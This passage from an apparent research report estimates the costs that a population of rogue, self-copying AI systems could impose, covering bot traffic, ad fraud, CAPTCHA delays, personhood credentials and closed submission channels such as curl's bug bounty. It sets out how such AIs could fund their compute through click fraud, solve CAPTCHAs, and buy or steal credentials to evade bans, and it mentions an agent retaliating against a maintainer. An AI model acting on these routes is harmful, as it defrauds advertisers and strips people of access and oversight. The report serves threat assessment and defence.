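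There is little sign so far of a surge in phishing or spam. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, up from 3.76 million in 2024. The number of spam campaigns it recorded fell from 81,710 in the third quarter to 45,355 in the fourth. Cheap AI writing may matter less for spam than for long scam conversations, because spammers could already send a million copies of one message for $80.

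### How much web traffic is automated?

Bots make up more than half of web traffic by most recent counts. The two main sources are the *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, which owns the security firm Imperva, and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites. PPC Land, Search Engine Journal, IBM's *The web's top user?* and The Dallas Express (2026), among others, report several versions of Cloudflare's figures.

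| Reported by | Period | Unit | Share from bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | 2025 | Web traffic that Thales observed | 53% |
| PPC Land, from Cloudflare | 2025 | Requests for HTML, the main file of a web page | about 57% |
| Search Engine Journal, from Cloudflare | 2 December 2025 | Requests for HTML | about 53% |
| IBM, from Cloudflare | June 2026 | HTTP requests, which can be for any file | 57.6% |
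| The Dallas Express, from Cloudflare | 2026 | Requests for HTML | low to mid 30s |

Both companies sit between websites and their visitors, so they see every request to the sites they serve. Some bots identify themselves, but the companies have to infer the rest from signs such as the visitor's IP address, speed and browser details. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"* reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, calls the data rough.

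Bots' share of web traffic depends heavily on the unit counted. A person who opens a web page may cause the browser to request one HTML file and 50 images and scripts. A crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, might request only the HTML from ten pages. The crawler would then have made 10 of the 11 HTML requests (91%), but 10 of the 61 requests for all files (16%). Counting visitors also changes the share. On Kanich and colleagues' pharmacy site, crawlers accounted for about 10% of the visiting addresses but 87% of the requests, excluding images. Confusing page requests with all requests could therefore change the share greatly, which may explain the much lower figure in The Dallas Express.

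Growth rates also depend on which websites are in the sample. Cloudflare found that traffic from AI and search crawlers grew by 18% between May 2024 and May 2025 on a fixed set of customers, but by 48% when it included customers who had joined during the year.

IBM describes June 2026 as the first time bots overtook people, but the same company's 2025 figures already put bots ahead in requests for HTML, and Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives bots 51% of traffic in 2024. Thales writes of a steady decline in human traffic, although its own chart shows the human share rising from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019 before falling to 47% in 2025. That history gives no reason to expect a smooth trend.

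### Most bots are not rogue AIs

Thales classes 40 percentage points of its 53% as bad bots and 13 as good ones. The bad bots include programs that copy a site's content, try stolen passwords or buy up goods to resell, while the good ones include search engines and AI crawlers. Prince says that "bot", "crawler" and "agent" mean the same thing and that people choose the word according to whether they approve. Some site owners disagree with Thales about which bots are good, since rules that customers wrote themselves blocked 11.9% of AI crawler sessions.

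Cloudflare's split is more useful for finding the AI share. According to PPC Land, Googlebot, which collects pages for both search and AI training, made 4.5% of HTML requests in 2025. All other identified AI bots made 4.2%, and other bots made 47.9%. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) does not count Googlebot as an AI bot because it has both uses. Even with Googlebot included, identified AI bots made less than a tenth of HTML requests.

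Users' own agents, which fetch pages to answer a question or carry out a task, were a small part of that. In Thales' data, they made up 15% of detectable AI traffic, and crawlers collecting training data made up the rest. If the same split held on Cloudflare's network, agents fetched about 0.6% of pages. But HUMAN Security, another seller of bot detection, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year (cited in Fortune, 2026). That is nearly 80-fold, though probably from a tiny base.

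A rogue AI is unlikely to identify itself, so it would not be counted in any of these AI categories. Thales says it can count only AI traffic that identifies itself or triggers a security rule, and it believes most of the rest goes unverified. The AI requests it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day, but Thales also expanded its detection of AI bots in 2025, so some of the increase comes from the wider detection. Even 25 million a day over a full year would be only about 0.05% of the 17.2 trillion bot requests that Thales blocked that year. A large number of additional AI visitors could therefore go unnoticed in the total.

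### What a crawler costs the website

Site owners pay for bots through their hosting bills. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, reported in 2024 that a single AI crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month, costing more than $5,000 in bandwidth. A bug had made the crawler download the same files repeatedly.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found in 2025 that bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those close to its readers. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which Wikimedia has to serve from its central data centres at greater expense. Bots can therefore account for a much larger share of a site's costs than of its page views.

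Bandwidth for ordinary page reading is cheap, however. Read the Docs paid about $68 a terabyte. Suppose a rogue population of 100,000 copies, the number Ånestrand's story gives for November 2026, loaded 10,000 pages per copy each day at 100 kilobytes a page. At the same price, those billion daily page loads would cost all site owners together about $7,000 a day, or $2.5 million a year. Staff time spent dealing with a site that slows down or fails could easily cost more. In Thales' data, 4% of AI crawler sessions set off the rules against denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a site with requests, although many of those sessions were presumably not attacks.

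### How a fake click earns money

An advertiser usually pays each time someone clicks on its ad, or for every thousand times the ad appears. An ad network places the ad on a website or app, keeps part of the payment and passes the rest to the site's owner. Fraudsters can set up a website, join an ad network and use bots to load the ads. They can also sell fake visits to other site owners, some of whom may believe the visitors are real. Companies sometimes click on a rival's ads to use up its budget, though they earn nothing from the clicks.

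Two criminal cases give unusually firm figures. In 2018 the US Department of Justice charged the people behind the schemes known as Methbot and 3ve. Methbot used more than 1,900 rented servers to imitate people watching video ads on well-known websites. 3ve used more than 1.7 million infected computers. According to prosecutors, businesses paid more than $7 million for Methbot's fake views over about two years and more than $29 million for 3ve's over nearly three years.

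White Ops, the bot-detection company that exposed Methbot, had estimated that the operation earned $3 million to $5 million a day. At the lower rate, Methbot would have taken the $7 million that prosecutors counted in less than three days. Prosecutors count only what they can prove, so the true loss was probably higher than their figure. But White Ops may have overestimated, because it multiplied the number of fake views by typical ad prices, and a fake view that an ad network catches may earn nothing. The gap is so wide that both problems may have contributed.

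A court later ordered Methbot's leader to forfeit about $3.8 million. If the group kept roughly that much, advertisers lost about $1.80 for each dollar it gained. The middlemen's share would explain much of the difference. The $1.80 does not include the cost of detection.

### Worldwide losses from $6 billion to $84 billion

Worldwide estimates of ad fraud vary almost as much as those of cybercrime. Juniper Research, which sells market reports, put the loss at $84 billion for 2023, or 22% of online ad spending, in work with Fraud Blocker, which sells protection against fake clicks. The Association of National Advertisers, whose members pay for the ads, had forecast $5.8 billion for 2019 in a study with White Ops (now HUMAN Security). Neither figure is an audited loss. The estimates cover different years and may define fraud differently, but growth in advertising alone can't explain a 14-fold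 difference in four years.

*Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce et al., 2014) estimates that a single botnet, which had infected nearly two million computers, cost advertisers on the order of $100,000 a day, or about $36 million a year. It would take about 160 botnets of that size to reach $5.8 billion a year, and about 2,300 to reach $84 billion. This doesn't disprove either total, because much ad fraud needs no botnet, as Methbot showed. But the $84 billion total would require an enormous amount of fraud that no researcher or court has measured, so the lower estimate looks much safer as a baseline.

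### What would a rogue population add?

Fake clicks suit a weak model because they don't require persuading anyone, only loading a page, waiting, scrolling and clicking in a way that passes for human. Simple scripts have done this for years, and Thales finds that AI improves the timing and disguise of bots without creating new kinds of attack. A model that writes one word every few seconds could still plan an afternoon's clicks and have a script carry them out.

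ZeroAccess's $100,000 a day came to only about five cents for each of its nearly two million machines. By Anthropic's estimate, that many household devices would provide only about 40 H100s' worth of AI computing power. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100,000 a day would pay for more than 2,000 of them. On these figures, a rogue population would get some 50 times more computing power by using its devices to click on ads and renting H100s with the income than by running models on the devices.

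That is an upper estimate, since it treats the whole advertising loss as the population's income. The figures are also more than a decade old, and human fraudsters already compete for the same money. Ad networks usually pay weeks after the click, and a copy that has to pay for computing today can't wait that long. They also refuse to pay for clicks they judge to be fake, and may close the account. Ad networks check who owns the site, so a rogue AI would face the same identity problem as in scams.

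If a population overcame all this and earned $36 million a year from fake clicks, advertisers would lose about $65 million, assuming they lost about $1.80 for every dollar earned, as with Methbot. That is about 0.01% of GovAI's $500 billion baseline for cybercrime. The extra loss would be smaller still, because advertisers who saw more fakes would pay less per click and some human fraudsters would give up.

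Multiplying new spam income by 100 would exaggerate its cost for a different reason. The ratio of 100 is an average, and much of the cost behind it is for filters that providers already run. At that ratio, a population that earned as much as Storm, $3.5 million a year, would impose $350 million a year on everyone else. If the existing filters caught the new spam equally well, the extra cost would be mostly a little more server capacity and a few more seconds spent deleting messages. The cost could approach or exceed $350 million only if the spam was good enough to get past the filters, or if providers had to build a new defence to stop it.

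## What do honest users pay in checks and delays?

Bots make up more than half of web traffic by most counts, and a website that wants to keep them out can't easily tell them from people. So it checks people as well, and each check takes a few seconds. A rogue population could add to these delays without stealing anything, because sites would tighten their checks if they merely expected more bots.

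### What the checks ask for

The oldest common check is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program, such as copying distorted letters or picking out the photos that contain a bicycle. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its logic as economic. The task is a little work for a person and a lot for software, and anyone who registers accounts at machine speed has to do that work every time.

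Invisible scoring is meant to spare people the puzzle, but it reduces their privacy. The site records how a visitor types and moves the mouse, looks at the device and IP address, and estimates how likely the visitor is to be a bot. According to The Telegraph India's *Websites no longer trust visitors*, people may never see a puzzle if the system rates them likely enough to be human.

With device attestation, a phone or computer sends a signed statement that it is a genuine device running approved software. Under Google's newest check, announced in April 2026, visitors who seem suspicious have to scan a QR code with their phone instead of solving an image puzzle (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services on Android, or iOS 15 or later on an iPhone, so someone who gets this check on a computer needs a fairly modern phone within reach.

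Other services text a code to a phone number or ask for a photo of an identity document. Phone numbers and documents are harder to replace than a solved puzzle, but the site may learn who the user is. A personhood credential would prove that its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

### People against machines

For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and had each solve ten CAPTCHAs. They compared the results with those of the fastest published attacks.

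| Check | People's time | People's success | Program's time | Program's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox (Google's reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| Image puzzle (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| Image puzzle (hCaptcha) | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Slider puzzle (Geetest) | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

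The table is a little unfair to people. The programs' figures come from separate papers, each of which attacked the puzzles of its own time. The 71–85% for the checkbox is the share of people whom Google let through without an image puzzle, so it reflects how suspicious Google was, not how often people made mistakes. The figures for distorted text show how often participants agreed with each other, and ignoring capitalization raises the lowest from 50% to 73%. But a puzzle that programs solve only about as well as people is still a poor barrier.

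The times may also be too long. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) timed reCAPTCHA v2 on real account pages at the University of California, Irvine, for 13 months. The 3,625 identified users didn't know they were in a study. Over 9,141 solves, the average time was 3.53 seconds, with 1.85 seconds for the checkbox and 10.3 seconds for image puzzles. The users were mostly young students, many on a fast campus network, so the general public is probably slower. In the Amazon study, solving time rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age, which would make a 70-year-old 4.5 seconds slower than a 20-year-old.

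### How many hours a year?

*Dazed & Confused* estimates that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. Its calculation assigns 497 million of those hours to the older distorted-text version and 322 million, over nine years, to version 2, although its introduction attributes the whole total to version 2. Both figures assume 100 million checks a day, based on the number of daily users reported in 2010. Searles and colleagues asked Google for better data, but its lawyers refused.

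An estimate for the whole web needs the number of checks a day, the seconds each one takes, and the value of an hour. As an illustration, 500 million checks a day at 10 seconds each take 5 billion seconds a day, or about 507 million hours a year. At $10 an hour, that time is worth about $5 billion a year. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
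| None (500 million checks, 10 seconds, $10 an hour) | 507 million | $5.1 billion |
| 100 million checks a day | 101 million | $1.0 billion |
| 3.53 seconds, the Irvine average | 179 million | $1.8 billion |
| 26 seconds, the slowest reCAPTCHA image average | 1.3 billion | $13 billion |
| $30 an hour | 507 million | $15 billion |

The cost falls to about $360 million with both lower inputs and rises to about $40 billion with both higher ones. The value of an hour is also debatable, because although ten seconds a day adds up to an hour a year, nobody could have done an hour's work in those gaps.

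For the nuisance scenario, the added time spent on checks matters more than the total. Google's system gave about one in five Irvine users an image puzzle. If sites everywhere started from that mix and raised the share to two in five, the average check would take 5.2 seconds instead of 3.5. At 500 million checks a day, people would lose another 86 million hours a year, worth about $860 million. If sites did this because they feared a population that earned $36 million a year from fake clicks, as much as the ZeroAccess botnet cost advertisers, the lost time alone would be worth 24 times the population's income.

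Some people also give up. In a follow-up to the Amazon study, 174 of 574 participants quit before finishing. They were facing a series of puzzles for very little pay, so the 30% rate is a poor guide to how many shoppers would quit. Even a much lower rate would matter, though. If one buyer in 1,000 gave up and the shop lost $20 of profit each time, the check would cost the shop 2 cents per buyer, close to the 2.8 cents that ten seconds of the buyer's time is worth at $10 an hour.

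### What AI solvers can do now

*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general-purpose models on 18 types of puzzle. On average the models solved 42–43% at the first attempt, and the best solved about 61%. At 60% per attempt, a model would succeed within three attempts 94% of the time. The models did badly when they had to count objects or click on an exact spot. In one puzzle GPT-5 added up the dice to 92 instead of 69. Adding counting and exact clicking to an easy puzzle cut the success rate of leading models from over 95% to zero.

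That protection may not last. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the standard puzzles and 62% of the harder versions. Tests that also checked how a model reached its answer, by requiring plausible clicks and drags, worked better. Claude's success rate fell to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

Those are large commercial models, but a small one can learn to solve puzzles too. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters on 20 types of puzzle. Its success rate rose from 11% to 72%, while two human annotators reached 94%. A model of that size set itself up on most of the unfamiliar hardware in Anthropic's test, so a rogue population might not need a large model to get past puzzles. However, designers keep inventing new puzzles. People passed those in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*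 (2026) 98.8% of the time, while the AI agents tested mostly failed.

Better puzzles still won't stop every bot, because a bot can pay a person to solve them. Wang and colleagues cite prices of 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. Even one cent would ruin a business like Storm's pharmacy spam, which earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, but it would barely affect a scammer who expects to steal thousands of dollars.

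Sites have responded by relying more on scoring and phone checks, and by checking people in more places. *Microsoft Bing Also Asking To Verify You Are Human* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Bing now makes some people pass a check before it shows them search results, as Google already did. Phone checks could raise attackers' costs, but probably not by enough to stop scams. If a $100 phone could pass 1,000 checks before Google blocked it, each check would cost 10 cents.

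### Blocking more bots means rejecting more people

A system that scores visitors to tell bots from people needs a cutoff, and a stricter cutoff stops more of both. Suppose a site has a million human visitors and a million bots. A lenient setting stops 90% of the bots and 1% of the people, while a strict one stops 99% of the bots and 5% of the people. The strict setting therefore stops another 90,000 bots and another 40,000 people. If turning away a person costs $5, the change is worthwhile only if the extra bots would have done more than about $2.20 of harm each. That could easily be true for a bank, but probably not for a newspaper.

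The Irvine study provides a rare measurement of how often a check wrongly flags real people. Users had to log in to the university's network before they reached the check, so nearly all of them were real people. Google's system, on its easiest setting, still showed an image puzzle in 20% of sessions. Only 19 of 9,538 sessions failed, so the puzzles delayed people but almost never kept them out. First-year students got an image puzzle about 38% of the time and final-year students about 13%, although the researchers had to infer from solving times who had received one.

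A wrongly declined payment is worse than a puzzle, because the customer may get no chance to prove who they are. Most payments are genuine, so even an accurate system can stop more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's system catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly stopping 1% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it stops 900 frauds and nearly 10,000 honest purchases. A locked account can do even more damage, since the owner may lose years of email and the ability to log in to other services. Cheap AI labour would make these mistakes harder to correct, because impostors could also write convincing appeals.

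Some people fail checks for reasons unrelated to behaving like a bot. A blind user can't solve an image puzzle, and a study that Searles and colleagues cite found that audio versions took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text. Making the audio clearer would help bots too. By 2017 a program could solve Google's audio puzzles 85% of the time, in about five seconds.

Phone checks shut out a different group. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that Android phones without Google's services fail the new check by default. Some people remove those services to protect their privacy, and they would have to give up either that protection or the websites that use the check. Phone checks also shut out people without smartphones, and document checks exclude anyone without an accepted document.

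### One credential per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose privacy-preserving tools for showing who is a real person online. In a typical design, an issuer such as a government checks each applicant once, perhaps in person, and puts a digital credential on their phone. The phone can then prove mathematically to a website that it holds a valid credential, without revealing whose it is. The site gets a pseudonym that stays the same on each visit, so it can ban someone who misbehaves. Each site gets a different pseudonym, so sites can't combine their records to track that person.

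The main argument for enrolling users is that it doesn't depend on AI being bad at puzzles. It could also save time. If enrolling took half an hour and replaced 10 seconds of checks a day, users would make up the time in six months. Enrollment could also limit each person to one account per site, which a puzzle can't do.

The privacy objection is more about the issuer than the websites, because the issuer knows who has applied and may hold their fingerprints or face scans. If proofs were quick and easy, sites might also demand them where people can now browse without any check. Mint's *Online protocol* expects such proof to be optional at first, then recommended and "eventually assumed". Anyone who lost their credential would then be shut out of much of the web.

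The other serious objection is that some honest users would be excluded. If an issuer wrongly refused 1% of a billion applicants, ten million people would be locked out. Having several issuers would give them another chance, but a site that accepted ten issuers would have to accept up to ten accounts from anyone who enrolled with all of them.

Knowing that a visitor is human also isn't enough for a site to decide whether to let them in, since any human scammer could hold a valid credential. Cloudflare points out that sites welcome some bots and want to block some people, and argues that behaviour and intent matter more than whether a visitor is human.

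### When an AI buys or steals one

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but someone else may be using it. Someone who needs money and rarely uses the services that require a credential would have little reason not to sell theirs. Suppose a rogue AI could buy one for $85, about what romance-baiting gangs pay for identity documents.

How much credentials would hinder scams depends on how quickly sites detect abuse. In the earlier scam example, one target in 200 pays and each approach takes $0.05 of computing, so the smallest profitable theft is $10. If a site bans the account after 100 approaches, the credential adds 85 cents to each one and the threshold rises to $180. With a ban after 20 approaches, it rises to $860, and many poorer people would again not be worth cheating. If the account lasts for 10,000 approaches, the threshold is under $12. Credentials might do least against scams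 that rely on long, friendly chats, which take the most money and are the hardest for filters to spot.

The privacy protection also helps the buyer. A ban on one site doesn't carry over to the next, because the same credential appears there under another pseudonym. A shared blacklist would fix this only if sites could link a person's pseudonyms, which the design is meant to prevent.

Stealing a credential would be cheaper than buying one. A rogue AI that took control of a phone might be able to use the owner's credential, and any ban would then fall on the owner, who couldn't simply enrol again because each person is allowed only one. The issuer could cancel and replace the credential, but it would have to check the owner's identity again, and people who had sold their credentials could claim they were stolen. Requiring a fingerprint for each use would make theft harder, but it would bring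 back some of the delay and wouldn't stop owners from providing their fingerprint for a few cents.

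## How much openness would be given up?

A host that cannot tell bots from people can check everyone or stop accepting things from strangers. A magazine can close submissions, for example, and a software project can refuse outside code. Crime statistics don't count this indirect loss, because nobody has stolen anything. It falls on both the host and the people who would have sent something good.

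### When it pays to close

An open channel is worth keeping as long as the share of good items, multiplied by the value of each good one, exceeds the cost of reviewing one item. Suppose a software project receives 100 bug reports a month and 10 of them are good. Each good report is worth $500, and reviewing any report takes $20 of somebody's time. The average report is then worth $50, so the project comes out $3,000 a month ahead.

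Now suppose automated senders add 900 worthless reports. The project's 10 good reports fall from 10% of the total to 1%, so the average report is worth $5. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $20,000 and turn up $5,000 worth of reports. The project would do better to close the channel and give up the $3,000 a month it used to gain. At 5 cents per report, the senders have spent $45 and may have earned nothing.

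With these numbers, the project breaks even when 4% of reports are good. If a filter cut the cost of a review to $2, the project could stay open even at 1%. But the rule includes only a report's value to the host. A fixed bug also protects everyone who uses the software, so a host may close a channel that is still worth having for those users.

### curl's bug bounty

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs inside a great deal of other software. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that it paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that turned out to be real fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

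Three or four members of curl's security team look at each report, and each spends half an hour to three hours on it, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). That adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours per report. When 15% of reports were real, the team spent roughly 10 to 80 hours on review for each vulnerability it confirmed. At 5%, it spent 30 to 240 hours. Some members have only about three hours a week for curl.

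curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026. It also moved its reporting to GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, but returned to HackerOne, its previous platform, on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the move a mistake). The junk then largely disappeared. By April the confirmed share was back to 15–16%, although reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, as Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

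Stenberg attributes the improvement in quality to better AI tools, not to the end of the payments. When someone asked online what had caused it, bagder (2026), apparently Stenberg's account, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Almost every reporter was now using AI, and the AI had become good at finding real flaws.

The curl project announced that it would refuse all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, 2026), although by the rule above it should then have stayed open. By late May it had been getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The rule fails to predict this because it treats the burden of a review as fixed. For a small team, another hour of review becomes a greater burden once reports have used up the evenings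 and weekends, so even good reports can close a channel if there are too many of them.

At one report a day and a 15% confirmation rate, curl would have missed about five real vulnerabilities during the month it was closed to reports. The team expected a backlog when it reopened, but only seven reports came in the first week, and one was a confirmed flaw of low severity (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). So most of the missing reports were not held until the reopening, and the people who would have sent them may have given up or never looked. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports no emergency during the break and a much happier team, which caught up on features and documentation. He doesn't yet know whether attackers gained anything, but he would be surprised if they had.

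The relief didn't last, and since 26 October 2026 curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts around it, Stenberg says that over 90% of submissions fall below high severity. The change keeps the reporting channel open, but he concedes that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws before users receive a fix.

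### Outside code

Other projects have had more trouble with pull requests, which are changes to the code that anyone can propose. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* cites one developer's estimate that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate, and mentions an agent that retaliates when a maintainer says no. The estimate is one person's impression, but if it is right, reviewing AI-generated pull requests is worthwhile only if each good one is worth more to the project than the effort of ten reviews.

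GitHub responded in February 2026 by letting projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to existing collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, GitHub's explanation of its plans, Wolf (2026) calls maintainers' restrictions "rational responses to an imbalance". Restricting pull requests to collaborators stops the flood, but it also shuts out newcomers who would have become collaborators later. A project might not notice that loss until its current maintainers leave.

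### A magazine that closed for a few weeks

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, closed submissions on 20 February 2023. Its editor, Neil Clarke, said in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023) that it had received 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones. Finding each genuine story therefore took only about 70% more work on average, far less than the tenfold change in the example. But the number of fake submissions was growing quickly, and Gizmodo reported nearly 35 times as many as a year earlier.

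The magazine paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, according to Willison (2023), so a sale was worth between $120 and $2,640. Clarke talked to other editors and wrote, in a post Willison quotes, that the flood seemed to hit prominent magazines that were always open to submissions much harder than those with short submission windows or low pay rates. He blamed websites that promote ways to write for money. Short windows offer only partial protection, since Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* reports receiving 2,800 stories in one two-week window and cites AI as a big reason.

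Clarkesworld, which reopened in March 2023, is the best evidence that a flood need not close a channel for good. Software that Clarke wrote now sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, while his other readers handle the rest. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* and earlier posts, says the magazine has since handled much worse surges than the one that closed it. A genuine story sent to the suspicious queue by mistake waits a few hours to a couple of weeks longer, and some of these stories have been published.

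In 2025 Clarkesworld received 14,805 submissions, not counting the ones that led to bans, and only 1.2% reached the second round of reading. So a channel can survive when only about 1% of what it receives is good, if rejecting the rest takes little enough work. But keeping submissions open takes a substantial amount of Clarke's own time, and the magazine has had to suspend its short submission windows for stories in other languages. Authors who write in those languages can no longer submit through those windows, even though the magazine is officially open.

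### Papers and web pages

arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before publication, has closed part of a channel. Since 31 October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere, because AI had made such papers quick to write. Other research papers can still go up as before. This is a sensible use of the rule, since it applies the restriction where the good share is probably lowest. It also means that a newcomer with a good survey of a field has to wait for a journal or conference.

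Websites restrict reading as well as writing. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose text had gone into AI training data. In about a year, site owners fully restricted roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. They did this largely through robots.txt, a file used to ask crawlers to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare went further and began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

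Some of these owners object to AI companies using their work without payment, and others mainly object to the hosting bills. Restrictions in robots.txt would cut off academic researchers and archives that obey them, but not a rogue AI that ignored them. If rogue crawlers became common, more owners would probably switch to technical blocks or require visitors to log in, which would stop more bots but also shut out more readers.

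### Calls and purchases that never happen

People apply the same rule to phone calls. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, four in five American adults said they don't generally answer their mobile phones when an unknown number calls. If most such calls are junk, ignoring them is reasonable, even though one may be from a hospital. Most people who ignored a call said they would check for a voicemail, which is an easy way to filter calls. Convincing AI voices would make voicemail a less useful filter.

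Fear also keeps people away from online services. The NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, found in 2015 that worries about privacy or security had stopped 45% of online households from doing at least one of four things: making financial transactions, buying goods, posting on social networks or giving controversial opinions. By 2017 the figure was about a third. These surveys provide little information about how much people would have spent or what they did instead, which matters because someone who buys the same shoes in a shop has lost only a little time. The fall between the surveys is a reason to doubt that lost trust always accumulates, although there are only two data points and both predate modern AI.

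### Can filters and deposits keep channels open?

Clarkesworld's filter works because its editor is willing to check the results. Code takes less human effort to filter because automated tests can show that it works, while no equivalent test can show that a story is good. Stenberg says that proposed changes to curl have to pass about 200 automated jobs before a person spends any time on them, and curl had not had a problem with junk pull requests when it ended its bounty. A capable AI could still write harmful code that passes the tests.

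Bans and reputation scores have worked poorly where new accounts are free. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation for bad reports, but the user can register again under a new account. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, curl tried a form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but it would probably do little against a rogue AI, which wouldn't have a professional reputation to protect.

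A refundable deposit would be harder to evade. curl paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability. Someone whose reports are real 1% of the time could expect about $11.50 per report, and would lose money if each rejected report meant forfeiting a $20 deposit. Someone who is right 15% of the time could expect more than $170 per report and would still make a good profit. But curl has since stopped paying, so the careful reporter would lose an average of $17 per report for helping a free project. Stenberg has so far decided against a fee, partly because handling payments and disputes is more work. Clarke also rejected one, writing on Twitter that it would sacrifice too many legitimate authors, according to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023).

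Vouching gives up less openness. Since June 2026, GitHub projects have been able to cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once and exempt people they trust (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). A newcomer can still send one good change and earn an exemption. But the cap applies to each account separately, so an AI population that could create thousands of accounts would get around it unless GitHub also checked who was behind them.

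These measures make permanent closure unlikely for any host that can afford some staff or good software. Volunteers who have neither are more exposed.

### How much could rogue AIs be blamed for?

Today's closures respond to people using AI tools and to companies collecting data, so they are good evidence of how hosts react to a flood, but not of how large a flood a rogue population would cause. Even at curl, most of the bad reports weren't obviously from AI. In mid-2025 Stenberg classed about 20% of reports as obvious AI slop and only 5% as genuine. The rest came from people or from AI use he couldn't prove.

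A population that has to cover its running costs would also have less reason than a hopeful amateur to keep sending work that nobody buys. Clarke says people keep submitting generated stories even though these never come near his standards, but a rogue AI that tracked its earnings would stop. If it could find real software flaws, it might report them for the bounty, which would help the project, or keep them for its own break-ins.

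The rogue population's share of the loss depends on how many junk reports the project already gets from other sources. In the earlier example, the project stays open until it receives 250 reports a month. Suppose people using AI tools add 100 junk reports, which cuts the project's monthly gain from $3,000 to $1,000. If rogue AIs add another 100, the project closes and they cost it the remaining $1,000. But if people had already added 200, the project would have closed anyway, and the rogue AIs' reports would cost it nothing.

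The upper limit comes from projects that receive no other automated junk. To close 1,000 of them, rogue AIs would have to send each one slightly more than 150 reports a month, at a total cost of about $90,000 a year. Together, the projects would lose $36 million a year, 400 times what the AIs spent. That is tiny beside the $500 billion baseline for cybercrime, but it excludes losses to the software's users. If closed channels delayed the fix for one flaw that a destructive worm later exploited, the damage could be many times the projects' own losses.

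## Who bears the losses?

When a fraudster takes money from someone's bank account, the loss may stay with the victim or pass to a bank, a phone company or an online platform. In most legal systems, this depends on who sent the money. A payment is unauthorised if the thief makes it using the victim's login details, and authorised if the thief deceives the victim into making it. Deceiving a victim into paying is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud in Britain. Romance baiting and fake investments, the scams that cheap AI conversation would help most, usually end in authorised payments.

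### One transfer of $5,000

The table shows who usually pays.

| Law | Thief uses stolen login details | Victim pays a caller posing as her bank | Victim pays into a fake investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Her bank | Her bank and the recipient's bank, half each | The same, unless the money goes abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange |
| EU, current rules | Her bank, at least at first | The victim | The victim |
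| EU, pending regulation | Her bank | Her bank | The victim |
| United States | Her bank, apart from a small share | The victim | The victim |
| Singapore | A bank or phone company that broke its duties; otherwise often the victim | The victim | The victim |
| Australia | Usually her bank | The victim, unless a firm broke its duties | The victim, unless a firm broke its duties |

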